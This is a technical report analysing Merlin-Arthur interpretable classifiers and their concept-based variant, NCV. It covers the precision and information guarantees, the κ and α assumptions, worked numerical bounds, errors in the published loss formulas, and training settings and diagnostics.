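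With two classes, a certificate of precision *p* leaves an uncertainty about the label of H<sub>b</sub>(*p*), the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*. This is 0.44 bits for the hull and 0 for the beach, or 0.22 bits on average, so Merlin's certificates provide on average 0.78 of the one bit needed. An auditor who knows only the average precision can still get a lower bound. The graph of H<sub>b</sub> bulges upwards, so the average of several H<sub>b</sub> values is never more than H<sub>b</sub> of the average precision (Jensen's inequality). Hence

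average information ≥ H(*Y*) − H<sub>b</sub>(Pr(*M*)),

where H(*Y*) is the uncertainty before anyone sees a certificate. In the example the bound is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 bits, slightly below the true 0.78.

"Information" here means the drop in uncertainty about an image's class when someone learns that the image contains the certificate. Textbook mutual information also averages over images that lack the certificate, so the two measures differ greatly when certificates are rare. Suppose a certificate appears in 1% of images, all from one of two equally common classes. Learning that it is present provides the full bit of information about the class, but the mutual information between the class and the certificate's presence or absence is only 0.01 bits. Turan and colleagues describe the bound in terms of presence or absence, and the bound would be false on that reading.

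Some certificates can also have low precision even when the average is high. If average precision is 90%, up to half of the images could have a certificate with a precision of only 80%. In general, the share of images with a certificate precision of 1 − δ or less is at most (1 − Pr(*M*))/δ.

The theorem is needed because average precision is hard to measure directly. Measuring it requires other images with the same certificate, but a piece of a complex photograph large enough to reveal the class almost never appears in another image. Wäldchen and colleagues explain how using a generative model to fill in the rest of the picture in many ways can mislead. If the certificate shows a ship, a generator trained on photographs of ships will add water around it. A faulty classifier that relies only on water will then label every generated image "ship", making it seem that the ship was the evidence.

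### The theorem for perfect players

Arthur fails on an image if he doesn't name the right class from Merlin's certificate, or if Morgana can get him to name the wrong one. When Merlin's way of selecting certificates is fixed, ε<sub>M</sub> is the share of images on which the best possible Arthur fails against the best possible Morgana. The optimal-player theorem states that Merlin's average precision is exactly 100% on some set containing at least 1 − ε<sub>M</sub> of the images.

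The proof covers only the images on which Arthur does not fail. Suppose that two of them, a boat and an island, both contain the certificate that Merlin sends for the boat. Arthur must answer "boat" to that certificate, because otherwise he would fail on the boat. But then Morgana could fool him by sending the same certificate from the island, so he would fail on the island. Therefore, no two of these images from different classes can both contain the certificate that Merlin sends for one of them.

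In the example, the best Arthur accepts hulls and fails on the ten island photographs that also show a boat, so ε<sub>M</sub> is 5%. Among the other 190 photographs, hulls appear only in the boat photographs.

The theorem doesn't cover the images set aside, and it doesn't show how precise the certificates are on the full collection. The average precision there is at least 1 − ε<sub>M</sub> for the boats and islands, but Wäldchen and colleagues built a dataset on which it is much lower.

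### Fish and fruit

The dataset has 14 images, made from six different fish and six different fruits:

| Class | Seven images |
|---|---|
| One fish or many fruits | Six images with a different single fish in each, and one image with all six fruits |
| One fruit or many fish | Six images with a different single fruit in each, and one image with all six fish |

Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second whenever he can, and Arthur answers with the matching class. This works on 12 of the 14 images and fails on the two crowded ones, which are also the only images where Morgana can fool Arthur. Completeness and soundness are therefore both 6/7, or about 86%. But each fish and each fruit appears in exactly two images, one from each class, so every certificate has a precision of 50% and provides no information about the class.

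The problem gets worse as the dataset grows. With 1,000 fish and 1,000 fruits, completeness and soundness would both be 99.9%, but precision would still be 50%. Soundness would be high because the many misleading fish Morgana can choose from are all in the same image.

Asymmetric feature correlation, written κ (kappa), measures how far a dataset allows this. Take a set *F* of features, such as all the fish, and consider only images that contain at least one of them. For a feature *z* in *F* and a class *l*, compute

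κ<sub>l</sub>(*z*, *F*) = P(*z* ⊆ *x* | *x* in the other class) / P(*z* ⊆ *x* | *x* in class *l*).

In the class "one fruit or many fish", only one image has any fish, and it contains every fish, so the numerator is 1. In the other class, six images have a fish and each fish appears in one of them, so the denominator is 1/6 and the ratio is 6. For a given class *l* and set *F*, we take the largest ratio among the features in each image and average these ratios over the images of class *l* that contain a feature from *F*. The κ of the whole dataset is the largest such average over both classes and every possible *F*. For the 14 images, κ is 6.

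Other games, such as the one in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, have the same weakness. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that its opposing classifier could exploit the fish-and-fruit code only on the two crowded images, so a guarantee for that game would also have to include κ.

### The theorem for real players

The second theorem allows all three players to make mistakes:

Pr(*M*) ≥ 1 − ε<sub>c</sub> − (κ/α) ε<sub>s</sub> / (1 − ε<sub>c</sub> + (κ/α) ε<sub>s</sub>/*B*).

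| Quantity | Meaning | Measurable? |
|---|---|---|
| ε<sub>c</sub>, completeness error | Share of images that Arthur fails to classify correctly from Merlin's certificate, in the worse of the two classes | Yes |
| ε<sub>s</sub>, soundness error | Share of images on which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class, in the worse of the two classes | Yes, for a given Morgana |
| *B*, class imbalance | Frequency of the more common class divided by that of the rarer one | Yes |
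| α, relative success rate | How reliably Morgana finds misleading certificates, compared with how reliably Merlin finds helpful ones | Rarely |
| κ, asymmetric feature correlation | How far features can be bunched together in one class and spread out in the other | Rarely |

The relative success rate, α, corrects for a weak Morgana. For each class *l*, it considers only images that contain at least one of the certificates with which Merlin convinces Arthur of *l*. It is the share of such images in the other class on which Morgana gets Arthur to answer *l*, divided by the share of such images in class *l* on which Merlin does. The theorem uses the smaller of the two classes' values.

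Suppose Merlin finds the hull in every boat photograph, but Morgana finds it in only five of the ten island photographs that contain a boat. Then α is 0.5 for the class "boat". The measured soundness error is 5% of island photographs, although 10% contain misleading evidence. Dividing the 5% by α gives the correct 10%. Morgana can be imperfect, as long as she finds the certificates Merlin uses about as often as he does.

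Giving both provers the same abilities usually makes a large α plausible, but Wäldchen and colleagues describe an exception. Each image in the first class has exactly *k* non-zero pixels, whose values sum to *s*. For each of these images, the second class has an image with the same *k* pixels and many other non-zero ones. Merlin sends the *k* pixels for the first class and any *k* + 1 non-zero pixels for the second. Arthur is always right because he can check the sum or count the pixels. The *k*-pixel certificates occur equally often in both classes, so they provide no information about the class. But to exploit them, Morgana has to find *k* pixels that sum to *s* among many others. This is a version of the subset-sum problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. Merlin can find the *k* pixels easily because images in the first class have no other non-zero pixels.

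Random search can also leave α very small. If an image contains *K* possible certificates and only one would mislead Arthur, a Morgana who tries *n* different ones finds it with probability *n*/*K*. (Wäldchen and colleagues print this fraction upside down.)

### How the proof works, with numbers

Take two equally common classes, a completeness error of 0.05, a soundness error of 0.01, κ = 5 and α = 1. The proof goes as follows:

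1. Collect the certificates with which Merlin convinces Arthur of one class. At least 95% of the images in that class contain one of them.
2. Every image of the other class that contains one gives Morgana a chance to fool Arthur. She succeeds on at most 1% of that class and is as reliable as Merlin, so the share of images with such a certificate is at most 0.01/0.95 times as large in the wrong class as in the right one.
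3. This limits the certificates as a group. A single certificate can be relatively more common in the wrong class, on average by a factor of up to κ. The ratio for single certificates is therefore at most 5 × 0.01/0.95, or 0.053.
4. With *r* images of the wrong class for every image of the right one, a share *r*/(1 + *r*) is wrong. Here that is 0.05.
5. For the 5% of images on which Merlin fails, assume the worst, a precision of zero. This adds another 0.05.

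Average precision is thus at least 0.90. Since H<sub>b</sub>(0.90) is 0.47, the certificates provide on average at least 0.53 of the one bit.

Only the ratio κ/α enters the formula, so a κ of 5 with an α of 0.25 is as bad as a κ of 20 with an α of 1. With the same two errors, the guarantee changes as follows:

| κ/α | Average precision at least | Information at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.67 bits |
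| 5 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.23 bits |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0 |

The guarantee disappears when κ/α reaches about 78, because a precision of 50% is compatible with certificates that provide no information.

No proof could remove κ from the formula. With 1,000 fish and 1,000 fruits, for example, κ is 1,000 and the formula guarantees a precision of at least 49.9%, while the true precision is 50%. An auditor who assumed that κ was 1 would wrongly report a precision of at least 99.8%.

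Unlike the equilibrium results of Anil and colleagues, the theorem doesn't require training to have converged. A builder can stop training at any point and apply the formula to the current players. But the formula needs the error rates over the whole distribution, and a test set provides only estimates of them. For *N* test images in each class, Wäldchen and colleagues add √(ln(4/η)/(2*N*)) to both measured errors, which makes the result hold with probability at least 1 − η. With 1,000 images per class and 95% confidence, this adds 4.7 percentage points to each error and lowers the guarantee in the worked case from 0.53 to 0.08 bits. The allowance is crude when errors are rare, but it shows how large a test set has to be.

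In general, κ also can't exceed the largest number of features in any one image. It reaches this limit in the fish and fruit example, where the crowded images contain six features and κ is 6. If features are rectangular patches of a fixed size, the limit is roughly the number of pixels. If a feature can be any subset of an image's *d* pixels, the limit is about 2<sup>d</sup>, which is too large to be useful for an image of ordinary size.

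Wäldchen and colleagues say they cannot currently confirm that a dataset has a small κ. They give two reasons why trained players might rarely exploit a large one. First, Merlin and Arthur have to learn a code on the training images that still works on the test images, which rules out many intricate sets of pixels. Second, the researchers conjecture that where κ is hard to compute, a set of features that exploits it is also hard to find. The first reason is weaker for a simple code, such as "any fish", which a network could learn easily.

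### The check on handwritten digits

Wäldchen and colleagues compared the bound directly with the true precision on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They trained the players on two pairs of digits, 2 and 4 and then 6 and 9, with a range of mask sizes. For each of Merlin's certificates, they searched the dataset for every image with the same selected pixels and counted the labels. One certificate from a "4" occurred in 13 images, all of them fours, and one from a "2" occurred in 16 images, all twos. To compute the bound, they assumed that κ and α were moderate constants.

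The bound was below the measured precision in every setting. It was close for larger masks but far below it for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two digits at those sizes. The theorem uses the error in the worse class, so the bound fell sharply even though many certificates were still precise.

The bound was closest when Merlin and Morgana used the same method, either two trained networks or two optimisers that search each image afresh. It was too pessimistic when Merlin was a network and Morgana an optimiser, because Merlin had to rely on what he had learned from the training images while Morgana could search the test images directly. A fourth version gave each class its own network, which served both provers. The aim was more stable training, but this version was the least stable of the four. Results for the other three versions varied little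 across ten training runs, except at small mask sizes.

Wäldchen and colleagues take the results as evidence that κ and α were moderate. The results show that these players didn't use a fish-and-fruit code, which would have pushed the measured precision below the bound. But κ could still be large, because the players may have failed to find a code that the data allow. Wäldchen and colleagues call for more extensive tests on other datasets.

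### Applying the theorem to concepts

The theorem covers only two classes, so Turan and colleagues apply it to one class at a time, treating all other classes together as "the rest". Each class *k* then has its own errors, imbalance, κ and α. The guarantee covers whether an image belongs to class *k*, but doesn't directly cover the choice among all the classes.

The paper doesn't compute the bound for any of its datasets, so the calculations below are this report's own. They put the published averages into the formula, with additional assumptions where the formula needs more than an average.

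CLEVR-Hans3, the version with three classes, is the favourable case. If the classes are equally common, the uncertainty about whether an image belongs to a given class is H<sub>b</sub>(1/3), or 0.92 bits. NCV's completeness is 98.9%, and Morgana never succeeded in the tests. If every class has the same completeness error and the true soundness error is zero, the term with κ and α drops out, average precision is at least 98.9%, and the certificates provide at least 0.83 of the 0.92 bits. If all the completeness errors were in one class, that class would have an error of 3.2% and a guarantee of 0.71 bits.

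A true soundness error of zero is a strong assumption. If Morgana fails on 1,000 test images, the real failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Using 0.3% instead of zero gives:

| κ/α | Information at least, of 0.92 bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

A perfect soundness score also doesn't determine α. If Morgana never succeeds, either no image outside the class contains any of the certificates that Merlin uses successfully, or some images do and she always misses them. In the second case, α is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. The 0.83-bit figure assumes the first case, which is close to assuming what the bound is supposed to establish. Turan and colleagues give Merlin and Morgana the same architecture and treat this as heuristic evidence that α is close to 1, but they don't estimate α.

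For ImageNet, the bound is uninformative for any κ and α. With 1,000 equally common classes, the uncertainty about whether an image belongs to a given class is 0.011 bits, because "no" is the right answer for 99.9% of images. NCV's completeness is 67%, so for a typical class the formula can't guarantee an average precision above 67%, even with perfect soundness. The remaining uncertainty, H<sub>b</sub>(0.67), could be as high as 0.91 bits, far more than the original 0.011. In general, with *K* equally common classes, the bound is uninformative unless completeness exceeds 1 − 1/*K*, which is 67% for three classes and 99.9% for 1,000.

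The bound is weak for datasets with many classes almost entirely because the initial uncertainty is low. Turan and colleagues attribute the weakness to the imbalance *B*, which is 999 for ImageNet, but *B* has almost no effect on the formula when the soundness error is small.

The certificates may be informative even when the bound is empty, because the theorem applies the worse of the two completeness errors to every image. For ImageNet, this means applying to all images a 33% failure rate that holds for only one in a thousand. A bound that weighted each error by its frequency could be much stronger.

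### Counting the features in a concept encoding

Turan and colleagues also say that κ is at most *m* if each image has at most *m* active concepts, for example because a prover selects only *m*. For CLEVR-Hans3, κ would then be at most 12.

This doesn't follow from the original result, which limits κ by the number of features an image contains. Turan and colleagues first define a feature as a single concept with its value, but when they apply the theorem they treat Merlin's whole selection as one feature. The theorem needs the second definition, since Arthur judges the selection as a whole. An encoding with 64 entries contains

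64! / (12! × 52!) ≈ 3.3 trillion

different selections of 12, so the original result only limits κ to 3.3 trillion. Even if a feature were a single concept, the limit would be 64, because the provers can choose from all 64 entries.

A small example shows that κ can exceed the mask size. Take four yes-or-no concepts, "hat", "boots", "rope" and "horse", and a mask size of two. One class has six photographs, each showing a different pair and neither of the other two. The other class has one photograph that shows all four. Merlin sends the pair that is present. Each pair appears in one of the six photographs of the first class and in the only photograph of the other, so κ is at least 1 ÷ (1/6) = 6, three times the mask size. Wäldchen and colleagues use the same construction with red pixels to show that κ can grow exponentially.

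The limit of 3.3 trillion is not an estimate of κ for CLEVR-Hans3. In a finite collection of equally weighted images, κ can't exceed the number of images in the larger class, and it may be far lower for real scenes. But the table shows that a κ of 1,000 would be enough to eliminate the guarantee at a soundness error of 0.3%, and nothing published about NCV rules out a κ that large.

### What the guarantee leaves open

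Turan and colleagues acknowledge that they estimate neither κ nor α, and they call the theory a "theoretical lens", not a certification of each dataset. With discrete codes, someone could try measuring average precision directly instead, as in the MNIST check, but this works only if certificates recur across images. Turan and colleagues warn that Merlin's selections from large vocabularies are often specific to a single image, which makes the estimates unstable.

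Measuring precision directly doesn't work with CLIP scores, because their exact values almost never recur. A certificate that matches only the image it came from has a measured precision of 100%, even if Merlin chose its 32 phrases at random. Rounding the scores would make certificates recur, but the measured precision would then depend on the rounding, and it would apply to the certificates Arthur receives only if he also used rounded scores.

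The guarantee also applies to the values in a certificate, not the names of the concepts. Under the theorem, the leaky score "young 0.95" from the earlier example would correctly count as highly informative about gender, even though its name refers only to age.

Turan and colleagues state that the guarantee is not causal. A certificate can predict the label through a shortcut that holds throughout the data, as "metal sphere" does in the training images of CLEVR-Hans. Wäldchen and colleagues quantify this by comparing a certificate's precision on the test data with its precision in the real world. If the two differ by *d* and the precision on the test data is at least 1 − δ, the precision in the real world is at least 1 − δ − *d*. For example, water strongly predicts boats in the photographs of PASCAL VOC, a standard object dataset, but real water often has no boats on it. When Merlin selects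 an odd-looking feature and the assumptions of the theorem hold, the feature is either informative in reality or misrepresented in the dataset. An auditor can use this to find biases in the data, but needs outside knowledge to judge which explanation applies.

### The extension to text retrieval

Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Hallucinations*, apply the bound to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Arthur is the language model, Merlin hides parts of the text that the answer doesn't need, and Morgana hides the parts it does need. To separate poor evidence from poor answers, they evaluate only the questions that Arthur gets right with the full text. They also define the explained-information fraction, which divides the guaranteed information by the information in the model's answers, (1 − H<sub>b</sub>(Pr(*M*)))/(1 − H<sub>b</sub>(*C*)), where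 *C* is the model's accuracy. With completeness and soundness of 90%, the guarantee is 0.28 bits, and if accuracy is also 90%, the fraction is 0.52. For questions that the model already gets right, the denominator is 1. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, a small Llama model scored 0 on this version after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.31 after training with both provers. Parcalabescu's later article with the same main title reports 0.55 to 0.6 on five of six dataset settings. It uses a stricter definition of soundness that requires Arthur to abstain on Morgana's text, so a correct answer from memory doesn't count. All these figures assume that κ and α are about 1. The theorem implies that a weak Morgana makes the guarantee too high if the calculation still sets α to 1, because a weak Morgana lowers the measured soundness error. Parcalabescu writes the opposite, that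 a weak Morgana only makes the result pessimistic.

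## Training the provers and the verifier on concepts

The strength of the guarantee depends on training Arthur to make few errors and Morgana to be about as capable as Merlin. Turan and colleagues adapt the original Merlin-Arthur classifier's training procedure to concept encodings. Training then takes much less compute, although they still list instability among NCV's limitations.

### The procedure

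1. Freeze the encoder, run it once on every image and store the encoding **c** = *g*(*x*).
2. Pretrain Arthur as an ordinary classifier on the full encodings, without provers.
3. Set up Merlin and Morgana as two separate networks of the same design. Each reads a full encoding and outputs one score per concept, written **r** for Merlin and **r̂** for Morgana.
4. Hold Arthur fixed and give him the soft certificates **r** ⊙ **c** and **r̂** ⊙ **c**. Change Merlin's weights to lower Merlin's loss, and change Morgana's weights to raise Morgana's loss.
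5. Turn each list of scores into a hard mask, with a one for the *m* scores of largest magnitude and a zero for the rest. Multiplying by **c** gives the certificates *S* and *Ŝ*.
6. Hold the provers fixed and change Arthur's weights to lower Arthur's loss on *S* and *Ŝ*.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 on each batch of images, for many passes through the training set.
8. In use, drop Morgana. Encode the new image, let Merlin select *m* concepts, and let Arthur answer from those.

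The provers never receive the label as an input. It is used only in the losses, so Merlin can work on new images exactly as he did in training. The training algorithm that Wäldchen and colleagues published, however, passes the label to both provers. Some of their provers are optimisers, and an optimiser Merlin needs the correct label to search for evidence, so he can help train and test a system but can't classify an unlabelled image.

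Step 1 can take a lot of storage. At 10,000 four-byte scores per image, ImageNet's 1.2 million training images require about 48 gigabytes. A builder using CLIP can instead store the much shorter image vectors and multiply them by the phrase vectors when loading a batch.

Pretraining gives the provers an Arthur who already responds sensibly to concepts. It also shows how accurate a classifier can be when it sees the whole encoding. Pretraining accuracy was 86.0% on CIFAR-100, 77.1% on ImageNet and 81.4% on COCOLogic. If completeness ends up far below pretraining accuracy, either the certificates are too small or training in the game has gone wrong. Completeness can also be slightly higher, as it was on CLEVR-Hans3, where pretraining accuracy was 98.1%. Wäldchen and colleagues also keep training Arthur on complete images during the game, alternating with masked ones, while NCV uses complete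 encodings only for pretraining.

### The losses

Arthur has *K* + 1 outputs, one for each class and one for "don't know". Softmax turns these raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities. Let *p*<sub>y</sub> be the probability of the true class on Merlin's certificate. On Morgana's certificate, let *p̂*<sub>y</sub> be the probability of the true class and *p̂*<sub>⊥</sub> the probability of "don't know". With natural logarithms, and averaging over the batch, the losses are

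*L*<sub>Merlin</sub> = −ln *p*<sub>y</sub>

*L*<sub>Morgana</sub> = −ln(*p̂*<sub>y</sub> + *p̂*<sub>⊥</sub>)

*L*<sub>Arthur</sub> = (1 − γ) *L*<sub>Merlin</sub> + γ *L*<sub>Morgana</sub>.

The weight γ (gamma) sets how much resisting Morgana counts in Arthur's training. Abstaining raises Arthur's loss when the certificate comes from Merlin, but lowers it as much as a correct answer would when the certificate comes from Morgana.

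Turan and colleagues write Morgana's loss in a less obvious form with two parts. The first is −ln of whichever is larger, *p̂*<sub>y</sub> or *p̂*<sub>⊥</sub>. The second is −ln(1 + e<sup>−|*d*|</sup>), where *d* is the difference between the logits for the true class and for "don't know". To see that the sum equals the loss above, call the larger probability *a* and the smaller one *b*. Softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities depend only on the difference of their logits, so e<sup>−|*d*|</sup> = *b*/*a*, and

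−ln *a* − ln(1 + *b*/*a*) = −ln(*a* + *b*).

This is the loss that Wäldchen and colleagues describe for the original classifier. The second part, which Turan and colleagues call a penalty, is never positive. It lowers the loss to account for the less likely of the two safe answers.

The formulas in the two papers are misleading in three places. The main text on NCV gives Morgana's loss as ordinary cross-entropy, −ln *p̂*<sub>y</sub>, which would penalize Arthur heavily for abstaining. The modified loss appears only in a footnote and the appendix. In the original paper, a bracket in the formula closes too early, so a higher probability for the right class would raise the loss. The printed algorithm also has Morgana lowering her loss, although the text correctly says that she raises it. With that sign, Morgana would help Arthur as Merlin does, and soundness would look excellent because no one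 was trying to fool Arthur.

### One pass with numbers

Suppose that Arthur responds to the two certificates of one image with these invented probabilities:

| Certificate from | True class | Don't know | All wrong classes together | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −ln 0.80 = 0.223 |
| Morgana | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −ln 0.70 = 0.357 |

In the two-part form, Morgana's loss is −ln 0.60 = 0.511 plus −ln(1 + 0.10/0.60) = −0.154, which again gives 0.357. With γ = 0.5, Arthur's total loss is 0.5 × 0.223 + 0.5 × 0.357 ≈ 0.29. Ordinary cross-entropy would have given 2.303 for Morgana's certificate and 1.26 in total, even though Arthur's most likely answer, "don't know", is safe.

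This image already counts as a success for both completeness and soundness, but training still uses it. Merlin looks for concepts that raise the 0.80 probability, and Morgana looks for concepts that raise the 0.30 probability. Arthur's update on Morgana's certificate raises both safe answers in proportion to their current probabilities, so the push towards "don't know" is six times as strong as the push towards the true class. Arthur therefore tends to strengthen whichever safe answer he already prefers.

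### Soft masks for the provers, hard masks for Arthur

The provers can't learn directly from hard masks. A slightly higher score for "fedora" changes nothing until "fedora" overtakes another phrase in the ranking, and then the certificate changes abruptly. Gradient-based training relies on how small changes in a score affect the loss, and with a hard mask they almost always have no effect. Soft certificates avoid this problem because every score has some effect.

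The drawback is that the provers practise on certificates that Arthur never sees in use. A hard mask can only keep a concept or remove it, whereas the soft scores of Turan and colleagues can be any real numbers, so they can also stretch a value or reverse its sign. An invented example with a mask size of two shows how far the versions can differ:

| Concept | Encoding | Merlin's score | Soft certificate | Hard certificate |
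|---|---|---|---|---|
| small cube | 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| small metal sphere | 0.94 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0 |
| large cylinder | 0.91 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0 |
| grey object | 0.88 | −0.8 | −0.70 | 0.88 |

Merlin has learned to present "grey object" as a negative number. Since step 5 ranks scores by magnitude, "grey object" enters the hard certificate with its original positive value, and "small metal sphere" drops out. Wäldchen and colleagues avoid this by having their prover networks output values between zero and one, and an implementation of NCV could do the same.

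For photographs, Turan and colleagues also apply an L1 penalty of 0.1, which grows with the total size of the provers' scores. This encourages the provers to put most of their weight on a few concepts, so that less changes when the hard mask removes the others. The losses given by Turan and colleagues don't include this penalty. Wäldchen and colleagues add 0.25 times the sum of the mask values to both provers' objectives. Since Morgana maximises her objective, the penalty has to be subtracted from it.

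Soft masks also make it harder for the provers to learn whether to select some concepts. The effect of a small change in a concept's score is proportional to the concept's value in the encoding. If "large cube" has a value of 0.03, the provers get almost no signal about whether selecting it would help, even when the absence of a large cube would determine the label. For the same reason, Morgana may miss misleading selections that use low-valued concepts. Turan and colleagues leave training the provers directly on binary masks to future work.

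### Networks and settings

All three players are Set Transformers for the object slots of CLEVR-Hans. A network with fixed input positions would have to learn the same rule for every arrangement of objects, and a cube and a sphere can occupy two of eight slots in 56 ways. A Set Transformer avoids this by using attention to compare the slots with one another.

To test whether this matters for the provers, Turan and colleagues replaced the two prover networks with ordinary ones and left Arthur as a Set Transformer. The table gives completeness on test images, averaged over 20 runs:

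| Mask size | CLEVR-Hans3, Set Transformer provers | CLEVR-Hans3, ordinary provers | CLEVR-Hans7, Set Transformer provers | CLEVR-Hans7, ordinary provers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.7% | 95.5% | 96.7% | 92.7% |
| 6 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 95.1% |
| 12 | 98.9% | 98.9% | 97.9% | 97.0% |

Soundness was at least 99.8% in every case. The Set Transformer had a clear advantage for small certificates, where the choice of each concept matters more. With 12 concepts, this advantage disappeared on the three-class dataset.

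For photographs, all three players are small ordinary networks. Preliminary experiments with other depths, widths and activation functions gave similar results. Linear players did worse because they fell back on simple correlations between concepts and labels. The main settings were:

| Setting | CLEVR-Hans | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur | Two attention blocks, width 128 | Two layers, 512 hidden units |
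| Merlin and Morgana | Two attention blocks, width 256 | Two layers, 512 hidden units |
| Mask size | 12 of 64 | 32 of 10,000 |
| Learning rate of Arthur | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate of the provers | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Passes through the training set | 50 | 100 |
| Batch size | 512 | 256 (512 for COCOLogic) |

For photographs, the training schedule multiplies the learning rates by 0.001 when progress stalls, with a minimum of 0.000001. All the learning rates therefore drop to the minimum at the first stall. The players hardly change afterwards, so flat training curves aren't evidence that the game has reached an equilibrium.

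Merlin and Morgana have the same learning rate in NCV, whereas in the original experiments on handwritten digits, Morgana's was a hundredth of Merlin's. A slow Morgana may make training more stable, but it may also miss misleading certificates that a stronger opponent would find, which would lower the relative success rate α and weaken the guarantee.

Kim and Lee organise training differently in their game for language models. They train in rounds, reset each model to its base version before training it again, and use one half of the data for the verifier and the other half for the provers.

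### Choosing the mask size

A larger certificate gives Arthur more to work with and a person more to read. Turan and colleagues tried several sizes on photographs. The table shows completeness with the standard deviation over ten runs. The row for 32 comes from their main experiments, and the others are from validation images:

| Mask size | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69.3 ± 2.7% | 56.0 ± 0.3% |
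| 8 | 71.2 ± 22.4% | 61.0 ± 0.3% |
| 16 | 81.8 ± 0.5% | 64.6 ± 0.1% |
| 32 | 83.3 ± 0.3% | 67.0 ± 0.2% |
| 64 | 84.0 ± 0.3% | 69.0 ± 0.2% |

Soundness was above 99.8% at every certificate size. Shortening the certificate from 32 to 16 phrases loses about two points, which seems a reasonable trade-off if people are going to read the certificates. Going from 16 to 4 loses nine points on ImageNet and more on CIFAR-100.

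The spread of 22.4 points in validation completeness for eight phrases on CIFAR-100 is too large for ordinary variation. Nine runs at about 78% and one below 10% would produce such a spread, though Turan and colleagues don't report the individual runs. Completeness on the training images was 87.4% with a spread of 2.6 points, so no run can have collapsed there. Soundness on the validation images stayed at 99.95% with almost no spread. Training completeness and soundness alone would not have revealed the failure, whatever caused it.

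On CIFAR-100, the gap between training and validation completeness also tends to widen with certificate size, from about 6 points with four phrases to 14 with 64. Training completeness reaches 97.7% with 64 phrases. On ImageNet, the gap never exceeds about 4 points.

Small certificates also help an auditor measure average precision, because discrete certificates recur more often across images when they are small. Reducing the mask size from 12 to four lowers the known limit on κ from 3.3 trillion to 635,376, but that is still far too high for a useful guarantee.

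But a certificate can be too small to state the whole rule. The rule "a small cube and a small metal sphere" contains five properties. If each code stands for one property, four codes can't cover them all, yet completeness on CLEVR-Hans3 is 97.7% with certificates of that size. Arthur only has to tell three classes apart, and part of the rule is often enough. A builder who wants certificates to express the whole rule should set the mask size by counting the rule's properties, and use completeness as a second check.

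### How much weight to give Morgana

Turan and colleagues varied γ from 0 to 0.5 and trained three models at each value. At γ = 0, where Arthur learns only from Merlin's certificates, soundness was 37.9% on CIFAR-100, 10.4% on ImageNet and 51.8% on COCOLogic, where they averaged over classes so that common ones didn't dominate. Completeness was still high, so accuracy alone would not have shown that Morgana could get a wrong label on about nine out of ten ImageNet photographs. At every positive γ they tried, soundness returned to nearly its usual level and completeness hardly changed.

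At γ = 0, Arthur is trained on Merlin's loss alone. That loss always counts "don't know" as a mistake, so training gives Arthur no incentive to abstain, and Morgana can win with worthless evidence. The low figures at this setting show that Arthur needs training against misleading certificates. They don't show how informative Merlin's phrases were, or that Merlin and Arthur had developed a code.

A small γ works as well as a large one. This may be because Arthur can abstain on Morgana's certificates without changing his answers to Merlin's, in which case the two parts of his loss don't conflict and a small weight is enough to teach him both. That should happen when Merlin sends good evidence, but it could also happen if Arthur learned to recognise the sender. Suppose Merlin's network included the phrase "candle" in every certificate, whatever the image showed, and Morgana's network never did.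 Arthur could then abstain whenever "candle" was missing. A capable Morgana would soon learn to include it, so this strategy only works while Morgana is weak. The experiments with γ don't rule out that Arthur learned to recognise the sender in this way.

Wäldchen and colleagues used larger weights of 0.67 and 0.75. Their masks were too small for a perfect strategy to exist, and the players alternated between good completeness and good soundness during training. Setting γ above 0.5 made training more stable. NCV's certificates for CLEVR-Hans are large enough for both measures to be close to 100%, and equal weighting was sufficient.

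The example commands in Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues' published code set γ to 2. In the formula above, this would give Merlin's loss a weight of −1 and train Arthur to misread helpful evidence. The code probably weights Morgana's loss at twice Merlin's, since that corresponds to the 0.67 in the paper. Before copying a value, it helps to check which convention a program uses.

### Training time

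Turan and colleagues compared NCV with the same game on pixels. There, the provers are larger image networks that score every pixel, and Arthur is an 18-layer image network. All times are rounded and refer to a single graphics processor, either an A100 or an A40:

| Dataset | Game on pixels | NCV | Linear concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1.3 days | 20 minutes | 10–15 minutes |
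| ImageNet | 3 days | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| COCOLogic | 4 hours | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | under 2 hours | 1.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | under 2 hours | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |

On the three photograph datasets, NCV is 14 to 94 times faster than the pixel version. That is a saving of one to two orders of magnitude, although Turan and colleagues describe it as one to three. Pretraining Arthur takes half of the five hours on ImageNet. The encoder runs only once per image, and a builder can reuse the stored encodings for every mask size, γ and random seed. This reuse helps because training is unstable and should be repeated several times.

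Some nonlinear classifiers on concepts take longer to train. Deep Concept Reasoning, which learns a logical rule for each class, needed more than three days for a single pass through ImageNet with 10,000 concepts, and Turan and colleagues abandoned that experiment.

### Signs of failed training

A falling loss can mean that Arthur has become robust or that Morgana has stopped working, because Morgana is trained to raise part of the loss. Wäldchen and colleagues observed the second problem in their experiments on digits. Once Arthur was sound, the Morgana network had nothing left to learn from and diverged. If Arthur later became vulnerable again, the network was slow to find the weakness. They also tried replacing the network with an optimiser, which finds a weakness at once but takes up to 200 steps per image, so it needs more computation than a single pass through a network.

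| Sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness is near 100%, but completeness is far below Arthur's pretraining accuracy | Arthur also abstains on Merlin's certificates | Allow more concepts, or lower γ |
| Average completeness looks acceptable, but one class is near zero | Arthur has given up on that class, which tends to happen with small masks | Allow more concepts, or penalise unequal completeness between classes |
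| Completeness is high and soundness is low | γ is zero or too small, or the loss punishes abstention | Raise γ and check Morgana's loss |
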